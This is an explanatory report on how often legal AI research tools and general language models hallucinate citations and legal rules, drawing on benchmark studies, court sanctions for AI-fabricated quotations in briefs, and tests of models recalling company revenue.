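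Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more room for a false statement. By a rough calculation, length seems to explain only part of the difference. The share of hallucinated answers was 21% for Lexis+ AI. If Westlaw had made errors at the same rate per word, and errors were independent of each other, its share would have been about 31%, but it was 44%.

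Two questions about a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, show how a search can create an error. GPT-4 did not hallucinate on either question, but Lexis+ AI did on both. In a similar exchange that the researchers describe, a user asked for the judge's notable opinions and Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which Luther was the plaintiff and a different judge wrote the opinion. The search had probably matched the name "Luther" and the word "judge," and the model then based its answer on the case it was given.

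### A paragraph missing from the bankruptcy rules

In a US bankruptcy, a creditor can file a complaint asking the court not to cancel a particular debt. Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure covers these complaints and their deadlines. If such a deadline is "jurisdictional," the court has no power to hear a late complaint, even if the other side never objects.

In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of Rule 4007 stating that these deadlines are jurisdictional, but the rules contain no such paragraph. Magesh and colleagues think the claim probably came from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the system had retrieved. If they are right, the model presented the court's view as the text of the rule, which gave it much more authority. The view was probably also out of date, because the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that the deadlines under a closely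 related provision were not jurisdictional.

The paragraph is a fabrication by any definition, even though the system had a database of real law and retrieved a real case on the subject. A lawyer could catch it by reading Rule 4007. The outdated law is harder to catch because the 1996 decision supports the claim, so a reader who checked it would also need to know about *Kontrick*.

### Where the tools went wrong

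The tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answers and infer likely causes of the errors. They could not see exactly which passages the model received, and many errors had more than one cause.

Searches that found the wrong material contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 20% of Westlaw's. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine," which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude," an unrelated term. For a bar exam problem about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The answer depended on the law of negligence, which the system had to identify as the issue before it could search for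 the right material.

Some sources were on the right subject but did not apply, because they came from another jurisdiction, concerned a different statute or were no longer good law. Inapplicable sources contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 23% of Westlaw's. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on searching cars from *Arturo D.* as current law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned *Arturo D.* Ask Practical Law AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current and cited three articles that discuss the end of that test, including one with "Overturning of *Roe v. Wade*" in its title.

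Faulty reasoning about the retrieved text was the most common cause of hallucinations in Westlaw. It contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, compared with 49% for Ask Practical Law AI and 28% for Lexis+ AI. In a dispute about the online game *Second Life*, a court noted that the game's owner had announced it would recognize players' intellectual property. Westlaw's answer wrongly attributed that recognition to the court. Four of the ten Westlaw examples in the paper give the opposite of what the court decided. Better search would not fix these errors, because the right case had already been retrieved.

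Accepting a false premise, a major problem for GPT-4 in the earlier study, contributed to at most 6% of any tool's hallucinated answers. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and GPT-4 usually corrected the user, and Ask Practical Law AI usually refused to answer. This does not show that GPT-4 had overcome the problem, because the two studies used different versions of the model, and an absurd claim about stolen sunlight is easier to reject than a false but ordinary claim about a dissent. In a trial before the main test, Ask Practical Law AI accepted that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, although she had joined the majority. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, it explained the supposed dissent by her views on international copyright.

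Misgrounded citations take more work to detect than invented cases. Searching for an invented case by name turns up nothing, but a misgrounded citation leads to a real decision, often on the right topic, that the reader has to study. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, and Magesh and colleagues suspect that its AI tool left such cases out of its citations. The tool sometimes repeated their outdated rules anyway, and these errors would be harder to catch without a flagged citation to warn the reader.

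### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study covered only Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a Thomson Reuters spokesperson objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching statutes and case law, and that Westlaw AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. The researchers replied that they had asked several times for access to the Westlaw tool and that the company had refused.

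Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers added Westlaw's results in May 2024. These partly support the objection. Westlaw gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, so the limited documents available to Ask Practical Law AI did cause much of its poor performance. But Westlaw, which the company had recommended for the job, also gave almost twice as many hallucinated answers, and was wrong or misgrounded on a third of the questions.

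Jeff Pfeifer, the chief product officer of LexisNexis for North America and the UK, told Law360, which LexisNexis owns, that the company's own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, but the article gives no figure. The disagreement is probably partly about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis promised that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, which is true if it means only that each link leads to a real document. LexisNexis nonetheless advertised the study's finding that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI, in a press release titled *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024).

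A stronger objection is that the questions were unusually hard. Magesh and colleagues chose many of them because the law was disputed or changing, and they state that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. They wanted to test whether RAG had eliminated hallucinations, as some of the marketing suggested. Hard questions are a fair test of that claim, and 34 hallucinated answers out of 202 are more than enough to show it is false. The 17% rate is much weaker evidence of how often lawyers would get hallucinated answers in their ordinary work.

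### Newer tools

The researchers noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during testing, and LexisNexis released a second generation of the product soon after they finished. A later commentary, LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, points out that the study also predates LexisNexis' Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025. The rates of 17% and 33% therefore do not describe either company's current products.

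Independent figures for the newer products are harder to find. Vaquill reports that Westlaw declined to take part in a 2025 benchmark by the testing company Vals AI and that Lexis withdrew from it. Vaquill sells a competing research tool, so it has an interest in saying this, but if its report is accurate, the benchmark cannot show whether either product has improved.

Tests of other systems suggest that the problem persisted after the models of 2024. The legal RAG system that Das and colleagues studied in 2026 still hallucinated in about a fifth of its answers. That rate cannot be compared directly with Lexis+ AI's 17% because the questions and grading were different. The HalluHard benchmark reuses questions from the Stanford set to test newer models that can search the web.

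## Legal claims when the model can search the web

Language models that can search the web answer almost all short factual questions correctly. According to *HalluHard*, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 95.1% of SimpleQA right when it could search and reason before answering, and roughly 3% of the test's questions are probably faulty. Legal answers are harder to get right because they usually run to several paragraphs of rules and exceptions, each of which needs an authority. The *HalluHard* benchmark tests such answers with and without search.

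### Conversations with required citations

The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from the Stanford set. The researchers kept the bar exam problems and the questions about well-established rules, recent changes in the law and issues the Supreme Court had decided, because these invite long answers. They left out the questions about a case's author, citation or year, where the legal databases had helped most. A language model wrote another 50 questions based on past California bar exams, and a law student checked them.

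In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness would testify that the night before the assault, the mechanic talked of visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. The model must explain whether this testimony is admissible. A second language model then plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim, and for legal questions the citation must give the exact page or paragraph.

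An LLM judge picks out the claims that have a citation, searches for each cited source, and opens the web page or PDF. It then applies two tests:

- **Reference:** The source exists, and every detail of the citation is right.
- **Content:** The source fully supports the claim.

Suppose the model answers the mechanic question by citing *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon*, 145 U.S. 285 (1892), in which the Supreme Court allowed a man's letters about his travel plans as evidence. If the model gives the volume as 154, the claim fails the reference test, and the judge automatically fails it on the content test too. If the citation is right but the model adds that such statements are allowed as evidence only if the speaker has died, the claim fails the content test, because *Hillmon* sets no such condition. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail either test.

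These tests are narrower than the Stanford researchers' standard. An accurate description of an overruled decision can pass both, and a false statement with no citation is not counted.

### Mistakes by the judge

One person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of them on references and 86% on content. The judge was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It rejected a citation to *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice* because it could not confirm the page numbers, which were correct, and it accepted a model's false claim that an opinion about the trademark "Fish-Fri" sets out a general rule on puns.

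Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, but the researchers do not report how many disagreements went each way. If all 14 disagreements about content went the same way, the true rate behind a measured 33% could be 19% or 47%. The reviewer was also checking the judge's existing verdicts, which tends to raise agreement.

The error rate also excludes any mistakes in claims that cite sources the judge cannot open, because those claims do not count as errors. This may matter more in law than in other fields because many legal sources are behind paywalls. The researchers left out Google's Gemini models with search because the judge could not open the links those models returned.

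### Large gains in research, small ones in law

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking, each with and without search. The table shows the share of claims that failed either test. For coding, it shows the share of responses with an invented package, function or installation command.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
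|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding (responses) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

In law, web search cut Opus 4.5's rate of unsupported claims by about a quarter, while GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate rose by two points, probably by chance. To limit costs, the researchers used only 100 of the 250 legal questions and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model. A two-point difference is well within the margin of error for samples of that size. Another model's rate of unsupported legal claims varied between 64.6% and 69.4% when the researchers changed only the randomness of its word choice.

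Differences between the questions explain at least part of the contrast with research papers. The legal questions are largely about rules and Supreme Court decisions that many texts discuss, and even without search, both models did much better on them than on the research questions. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, whose details a model is unlikely to get right on its own, so search had more room to improve the answers. The Stanford test had a similar pattern. If *HalluHard* had kept the questions about authors and citations, search would probably have looked more useful in law.

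News coverage has mostly used the averages. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that Opus 4.5 with search still gives incorrect information in nearly a third of cases. That figure, 30.2%, is an average that counts individual claims in three fields and whole responses in the fourth. Many of the claims counted as failures may be true, because a claim fails if the cited source does not support it or if the citation has a wrong page number.

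All the models in the study date from August to December 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them. Among the models tested, newer and larger ones generally did better. In law without search, the rate was 77.3% for the small GPT-5-nano, 52.8% for GPT-5 and 46.4% for GPT-5.2, all without extended reasoning. Current models probably have lower rates than those in the table.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

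On the study's research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with failed references from 38.6% to 7.0% and the share with unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, failed references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

The content figures include the failed references, because a claim with a bad reference also fails on content. Subtracting the rate of failed references from the overall rate gives the rate of misgrounded citations.

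| Research questions | Failed reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

For GPT-5.2 Thinking, nearly all of the improvement came from better references. Misgrounded citations, in which a real paper does not support the claim, made up almost the same share of its claims with search as without. The share for Opus 4.5 halved with search but was still more than a fifth.

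In one claim in the study, about SimpleQA, the model cited the right paper with the right details but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge." According to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time.

The researchers suggest that titles appear in many places online, while a paper's detailed findings usually appear only in its full text. A model can correct a title from a search result, but it has to read the paper to correct a detail, and the models they tested could not open PDFs directly from search links. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedia-style sources and GPT cited more research papers, which may explain why Claude's claims passed more often. If so, part of Opus 4.5's advantage comes from choosing sources that are easy to read. That advantage would be less useful to a lawyer, who can't cite an encyclopedia in court as authority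 for what a statute requires.

The study does not give this breakdown for law. Court opinions are also long, and a case's name appears in many more places than the court's reasoning does, so the same mechanism probably applies, but this is a guess.

### Reasoning effort and follow-up questions

Additional reasoning improved GPT-5.2's legal answers more than search did. The table shows the share of unsupported legal claims without search, at different settings for how much the model reasons before answering.

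| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not reported |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

Without search, GPT-5.2 at high effort had a lower error rate than either model had with search. The search tests used each model's default effort (medium for GPT-5.2 Thinking), so they do not measure the effect of combining search with high effort. Medium effort did worse than low with no obvious explanation, which is another reason not to read much into a gap of a few points.

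Extra reasoning did not improve Opus 4.5's rate of unsupported claims, and it may have increased the number of errors per answer. The number of different sources in the sampled claims rose from 734 at low effort to 1,073 at high effort, and the researchers found that models that reason more tend to write longer answers. The rate would not show an increase in errors per answer because the judge checks at most five claims in each. At a 45% rate, an answer with 20 claims contains nine unsupported ones, while an answer with ten contains four or five. DeepSeek's reasoning model also had about the same rate in law as its ordinary chat model (55.7% against 56.4%).

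Hallucination rates in law, research and medicine rose over the course of a conversation. The researchers attribute this to the model reading its own earlier mistakes and building on them. To support this, they counted how many wrong references from the first answer reappeared later in the research conversations. GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20%), and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). Repeated references can therefore explain only part of the rise.

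Harder questions may explain some of the rest. Under the prompt, legal follow-ups must be specific and focus on precedents, cases or principles, so the third question may require more obscure knowledge than the first. In coding, the follow-ups moved from building a whole program to fixing one function, and the error rate fell. Starting a new chat would keep an earlier wrong citation from carrying over into later answers, but it would not make a difficult follow-up easier.

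### Obscure facts are riskier than invented ones

The Stanford researchers found that models from 2023 tended to accept invented court cases as real. *HalluHard* includes a separate experiment on invented facts, with 350 short questions about art, research papers, geography, history and science. The art and research questions use the same templates for obscure real items and invented ones. One question asks for the identifier of a real paper on Covid plasma donors that has six citations. Another asks who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials," a paper that does not exist.

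The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the obscure real ones. The researchers attribute this to the training text, in which an invented title left no trace but a little-known paper left enough to prompt a guess. HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, calls this a "dangerous middle zone," in which models fill in missing details with likely ones. GPT-5.2 abstained more when it reasoned first, especially on obscure facts, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

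None of the 350 questions is about law. The closest legal equivalent is probably a real but rarely cited district court decision. If the pattern holds for such decisions, a lawyer who tests a chatbot with a made-up case and sees it decline has learned little about how it will handle a real but obscure one.

### A correct citation for the wrong rule

A legal answer can pass both citation tests and still get the law wrong. *LexAgentHallu* covers such errors in Chinese law. One sample case concerns Xiao Zhang, a salesperson who may not sign contracts worth more than 500,000 yuan. Zhang signs one for 1 million yuan in the company's name and stamps it with the company seal. The client has already checked with the company's finance department, which confirmed Zhang's position but did not mention the limit. Under the rule of apparent agency in Article 172 of China's Civil Code, the contract binds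 the company because the client has good reason to believe that Zhang has authority.

A model could get this case wrong in at least three ways that have nothing to do with inventing a source:

- **Confused concept:** The model treats the case as ordinary unauthorized agency and concludes that the company is not bound.
- **Misstated element:** The model correctly identifies apparent agency but says that it requires someone to be at fault. The rule requires good faith and reasonable reliance.
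- **Omitted exception:** The model says that the seal settles the matter and does not mention that apparent agency fails if the client acted in bad faith. This counts as an error only if the exception decides the outcome, as it would if the client had known about the limit.

Checking claims one at a time would catch the misstated element, because Article 172 does not mention fault. It could easily miss the confused concept, since the model might quote the article on unauthorized agency word for word. It would also miss the omitted exception, because no sentence in the answer is false. To find these two errors, the grader has to know which rule applies and which exceptions matter.

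*LexAgentHallu* therefore gives its LLM judge a checklist for each question. The checklist covers 19 kinds of legal error, including invented sources, wrong deadlines and facts not in the case, as well as the three above. Anthropic's Claude drafted the checklists from answers that legal experts had verified, and the experts then reviewed the drafts. The judge also checks for eight kinds of error in how the model works, such as contradicting itself or misreading a search result.

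The benchmark has 3,414 questions from existing Chinese legal tests and recent bar exams. To make it hard, the researchers kept a question with a fixed answer only if six other models had each failed it four times. Two experts did all the annotation in about 170 to 250 hours, or less than five minutes per question, so the reference answers and checklists probably still contain some errors.

### Legal errors in nearly nine out of ten runs

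The researchers tested 18 agents, systems in which a model uses tools to work through a task in several steps. Fifteen of them combined one of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one of three sets of instructions for planning and using tools. These agents could search statutes and past cases, look up the exact text of an article, check whether it applied to the facts, and search the web. The other three were smaller models that their developers had trained specifically for legal research with search.

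The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro using the common ReAct method, made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs, and the worst did so in 98.7%. For the 19 kinds of legal error alone, the rates ranged from 87.5% to 94.4%. Legal errors were most common in written case analyses, where nearly every run had at least one, compared with 82% of runs on legal knowledge questions.

These rates are very sensitive to false alarms by the judge, because a single one marks the whole run as wrong. Suppose the judge wrongly reported an error in 5% of its checks, and these mistakes were independent. With 19 checks per run, it would mark 62% of flawless runs as containing a legal error. The judge agreed with human experts on 86.9% of decisions, so a false alarm rate of 5% is possible, but the researchers do not report how many of the disagreements were false alarms.

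A more robust measure is the share of relevant kinds of legal error that the judge found in each run. This share averaged between 26% and 36%, depending on the agent, and a false alarm rate of 5% would raise it by no more than five percentage points. If most of the 19 kinds are relevant to a question, even the agent with the lowest share made about four or five different kinds of legal error per run. This is consistent with the high error rates per run. However, the questions are much harder than most that a lawyer would ask.

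The errors also tend to occur together. A run with a wrong deadline was 2.8 times as likely as the average run to describe the wrong route for an appeal. A lawyer who finds one procedural mistake in an answer therefore has reason to doubt the rest of the procedure.

On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the agents' runs that reached the right answer still contained a legal error. The judge reads every step of the agent's work, so this figure may include errors that did not appear in the final answer. The legal errors matter most to users who rely on the explanation as well as the conclusion, such as a lawyer writing a memo.

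Extra checking did little to reduce legal errors. One of the three methods, LawThinker, adds a step in which the agent checks the articles it has found and whether they fit the facts. With GPT-5.4, 46% of LawThinker runs had an error in how the agent worked, compared with 60% of ReAct runs, but about 90% of runs with each method had a legal error. With the smallest of the five models, LawThinker made errors in how the agent worked more common and left legal errors unchanged. Every agent in the test had search tools, so the results do not show how many legal errors the tools prevented.

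## False citations in briefs filed with courts

Benchmarks measure how often models make legal errors, but not how many of those errors a lawyer would catch before relying on the answer. Court decisions record some errors that nobody caught in time. One of the most detailed decisions is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), in which a lawyer had drafted two appeal briefs with CoCounsel, an AI tool that Thomson Reuters offers with its Westlaw database.

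### Three invented quotations in *United States v. Farris*

John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal drug-trafficking case in Kentucky. The trial court applied a sentencing enhancement because it found that he had played a leading role. Farris appealed, and his court-appointed lawyer filed a main brief and a reply. The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results." When they read the brief, they found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited:

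- A sentence attributed to the official commentary on the federal Sentencing Guidelines, to the effect that knowing about an offense does not make someone a participant.
- A statement attributed to *United States v. Washington* (2013) that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient."
- A statement attributed to *United States v. Anthony* (2002) that there was no evidence the defendant had directed or supervised anyone.

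All three sources are real. The judges searched other relevant authorities for the same or similar wording and found none, so a mixed-up citation was an unlikely explanation.

The briefs also misdescribed both cases. They cited *Washington* as reversing an enhancement like Farris's, but the court upheld the enhancement in that case. In *Anthony*, the court did vacate an enhancement, but only over a counting method that had no bearing on Farris's appeal. The defendant in *Anthony* had conceded that he was a director and supervisor.

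On February 23, 2026, the court ordered the lawyer to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs and how he had checked them. He answered that a staff member had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and that he had then worked on the draft for six hours. The reply brief was written the same way. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and he had never used it for an appeal brief. He admitted that AI had produced the quotations and that he had not adequately verified the draft.

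The court removed Farris's lawyer from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him to its chief judge for possible discipline. It also sent the opinion to the trial court and the Kentucky bar. A new lawyer has to write new briefs, which further delays the appeal.

The documents supplied to CoCounsel came from Farris's own case. The court reported no errors about the facts in those documents, although it was mainly examining the legal citations. For precedents, the tool had to use the Westlaw database or what its model had learned in training. The opinion does not establish which it used, so CoCounsel may have retrieved *Washington* and misread it, or never retrieved it.

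All the errors favored Farris. This may be a particular risk of asking a model for a brief, because the request calls for precedents that support one side, whether or not any exist.

### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

The best-known earlier incident is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, records that lawyers suing an airline used ChatGPT, a general chatbot, because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that do not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned these cases, the plaintiff's lawyers defended them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that the plaintiff's lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and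 their firm.

The two cases contain four kinds of error, which take increasing amounts of work to find.

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Varghese*, in *Mata* | Look up the name or citation |
| The case exists, but the quotation does not | The *Washington* quotation, in *Farris* | Search the opinion for the words |
| The brief gives the wrong outcome | *Washington* "reversed" an enhancement | Read how the court ruled |
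| The brief gives the right outcome but the wrong reason | *Anthony* vacated an enhancement for lack of evidence | Read the court's reasoning |

The *Anthony* error is the hardest to catch because a reader who checks only the outcome will find that the court vacated the enhancement. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for a claim it does not support passes a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's citation checker.

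The Farris briefs cited no invented cases, as one might expect from a tool that can look cases up, but two briefs are weak evidence that a database prevents invented citations. General chatbots also make the subtler errors. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten instances of fabricated case law, seven misrepresentations of case law and one false quotation.

Deleting an invented quotation may leave the false claim in place. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026), a Delaware judge, described a brief that a lawyer had revised with AI. The day after the other side reported invented quotations, the lawyer filed a corrected version that dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. It still cited one decision for a principle about the financial interests of fiduciaries (people legally bound to act for others), though the decision concerns the use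 of corporate money for personal benefit. The lawyer insisted that the authorities "are real" and supported his arguments. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the court later ordered him to pay $2,500.

### A large firm's emergency motion

Training and a second review can also fail to prevent false citations. Sullivan & Cromwell, which Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) calls one of Wall Street's prominent law firms, apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge for errors in an emergency motion prepared in April 2026. Its letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), says the firm requires lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, with the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything." The lawyers who prepared the motion did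 not follow this policy, and a separate citation review missed the errors. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed them out.

The letter corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many of the corrections change a page number, a volume, a year or a quotation. The firm says that some of the errors were AI hallucinations and that others appear to be at least partly manual, but it does not say which are which.

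It also corrected errors in its other filings that it does not attribute to AI, including wrong subtitles for reports by the United Nations human rights office and Amnesty International. Readers might easily mistake such a subtitle for a model's invention, so they often cannot tell from the error alone whether a person or a model made it.

### More than 2,300 decisions

Damien Charlotin, who has taught legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 to find out whether they were a real problem for courts. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin concludes that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

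Charlotin's tracker includes a decision only if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was used. Other trackers have looser rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October by counting suspected as well as confirmed ones.

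The database labels the errors in each case as, for example, fabricated case law, false quotations or misrepresented case law, but its public page gives no totals for each type. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) lists fabricated citations as the most common type in incidents from May 2023 to mid-December 2025, with misrepresented precedents and false quotations also frequent. The mix may be changing. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, as saying in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

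Vaquill counted 1,492 US entries in the database on October 12, 2026. Most of them (885) involved people representing themselves, and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction, since the database also includes warnings and orders to explain.

The labels seem fairly reliable. A researcher writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reviewed 117 US entries listed under lawyers and other legal staff and found that two involved people representing themselves and one was a duplicate.

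Only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name the AI tool used. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. These numbers do not show which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with each. Lawyers explaining themselves to a judge may also be more willing to name a respected legal product than a free chatbot.

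### Why the count is not an error rate

The database can't be used to calculate an error rate for AI-assisted filings, because it includes only some of the filings that contain hallucinations, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are in total.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, divides about 955 known US incidents by the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, giving about one incident per 41,000 cases. This is a reasonable measure of how rarely courts document the problem, but most of those cases may not have involved AI. If AI had helped with filings in only 1% of them, the rate among the cases that used it would be about one in 400. Clio also notes that the count excludes errors nobody caught.

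Two studies estimate how often people use AI to draft complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. *The New Pro Se* (2026) looked for signs of AI drafting in federal complaints by people without a lawyer. It flagged 13.9% of those not written on a standard form, after subtracting the share it flagged in complaints from before generative AI. *Pro Se Automation* sampled 1,600 federal complaints and found that the flagged share rose from almost zero to more than 18% in 2026.

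Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark cited for the accuracy of the detector used for the second figure did not include legal text, and that AI detectors disproportionately flag writing by non-native speakers of English. The near-zero result for older complaints suggests that false alarms were rare in that sample, but the detector could still miss AI text that a person has edited. Neither figure measures how many lawyers use AI to write briefs.

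Whether false citations are caught depends partly on luck and on who reads the brief. In *Farris*, an unedited file name alerted the judges. In the Sullivan & Cromwell case, another large firm checked the citations, which an opponent without a lawyer might not have been able to do. Part of the Sullivan & Cromwell motion also asked the court to act without notice to the other side, in which case the judge may be the only person who checks the brief before the ruling.

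Some errors are discovered without any mention of AI. Brinsa describes a Justice Department finding that a federal prosecutor attributed fabricated quotations to a draft filed by mistake and did not disclose that an AI platform had produced them. If investigators had accepted that explanation, the incident would probably never have been counted as an AI case.

Growth in use also makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and courts notice a hallucination in 2% of them, which makes 200 incidents. If lawyers file 100,000 the next year and the rate falls to 0.5%, there will be 500 incidents, even though each brief is only a quarter as likely to contain such an error. The rise in US entries involving lawyers, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, is therefore compatible with improving tools.

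The count has fallen recently. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, which is plausible, especially if AI use is still growing.

But part of the decline is probably due to a delay in recording decisions. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, about 1,630 of the decisions now in the database had been issued by mid-May. The database listed only 1,455 at the time, so Charlotin must have added around 175 later. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise in the same way. The count could also fall if briefs contained fewer invented cases and more misdescribed real ones, because courts are less likely to notice those.

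The decisions are much stronger evidence against claims that a tool never hallucinates, since one confirmed example refutes such a claim. In a 2023 statement reproduced by LLRX, Casetext, which originally developed CoCounsel, promised that the product "does not make up facts" because it answers from a database of real law or not at all. The product has changed since then, and Magesh and colleagues' rates of 17% to 33% are for other tools, so nobody outside the company knows how often the current version fails. But in *Farris*, CoCounsel produced three quotations that do not exist, and they were still in the brief after a lawyer with 40 years of experience had spent six hours editing it.

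## Company facts from annual reports and other filings

Company facts are easier to grade than legal claims because most of them have one right answer in a public document. Companies listed in the United States file annual reports (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (10-Q) and notices of major events (8-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them online. Researchers can therefore give a model the same question with no filing, with a search over many filings, or with the right page, and compare the error rates.

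### Revenue figures from memory

Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, asked models for the revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies in years from 1980 to 2022, a total of 197,011 questions. The models had no documents or tools. An answer counted as right if it was within 10% of the true figure and wrong if it was further off. A reply without a figure counted as neither.

The 10% limit is lenient. If Kestrel Pumps' revenue was €412.6 million, any figure between about €372 million and €453 million would pass. Many companies' revenue changes by less than that in a year, so a model could often pass by giving the previous year's figure. The researchers repeated the analysis with limits of 5% and 20% and found the same patterns.

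The models were much more accurate about recent years. Meta's Llama 3 70B gave the right 2017 revenue for 54.2% of companies, but the right 1995 revenue for only 6.3%. The trend was similar among 430 companies with figures for every year, so new listings and bankruptcies do not explain it. All the models did slightly worse on 2021 and 2022, perhaps because there was less time for those figures to be repeated in other texts before training.

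Llama 3 70B was also more often right about larger companies. Multiplying a company's market value by ten multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. At that rate, if the model answered correctly for 10% of companies worth $100 million, it would do so for about 23% of those worth $1 billion. The odds of a wrong figure also rose, by about a fifth. Both can rise because the model leaves fewer questions about larger companies unanswered.

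The hallucination rate, calculated as on AA-Omniscience as a share of the questions not answered correctly, was also higher for recent years. A model seems more likely to produce a figure for a company that appeared in its training data, whether or not it can produce the right one. *HalluHard* similarly found that models guessed more about obscure real items than about invented ones. Someone who asks about a large company's recent revenue is therefore more likely to get the right figure, but less likely to find out when the model doesn't have it.

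The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones probably recall more and abstain more often, judging by the progress on AA-Omniscience. *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance* (Kang and Liu, 2023) tested recall of historical stock prices and found serious hallucination. Stock prices are harder to memorize than revenue because they change every trading day.

### One set of questions, five ways to supply the filings

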